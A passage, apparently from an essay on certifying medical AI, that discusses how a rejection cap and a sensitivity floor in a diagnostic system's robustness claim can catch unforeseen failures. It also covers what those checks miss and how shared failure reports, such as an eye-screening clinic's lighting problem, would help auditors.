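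Two parts of the example claim also cover problems that nobody predicted. The rejection rule applies to any X-ray that looks unusual, whatever the cause, and the claim fails if the system rejects more than 10% of X-rays. In the Thai clinic, a cap like this would have revealed the problem within days. The sensitivity floor can also reveal unexpected problems if the hospital keeps checking it after installation, because sensitivity below 85% counts as a failure even if nobody can explain it.

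Neither part detects every problem. A changed definition of the disease, for example, triggers no rejections, and the floor detects it only if somebody establishes the correct diagnoses under the new definition. A manufacturer could also abuse the list by naming three changes that the network is known to handle. Owotogbe and colleagues' requirement to justify exclusions discourages this, but an auditor can judge the justification only by comparing it with what usually goes wrong in similar systems. The need for that comparison is the best argument for Tamponi and colleagues' medical list and repository. Once one clinic had reported the trouble with lighting, every later claim for eye-screening software would have to include lighting or explain why it was left out.
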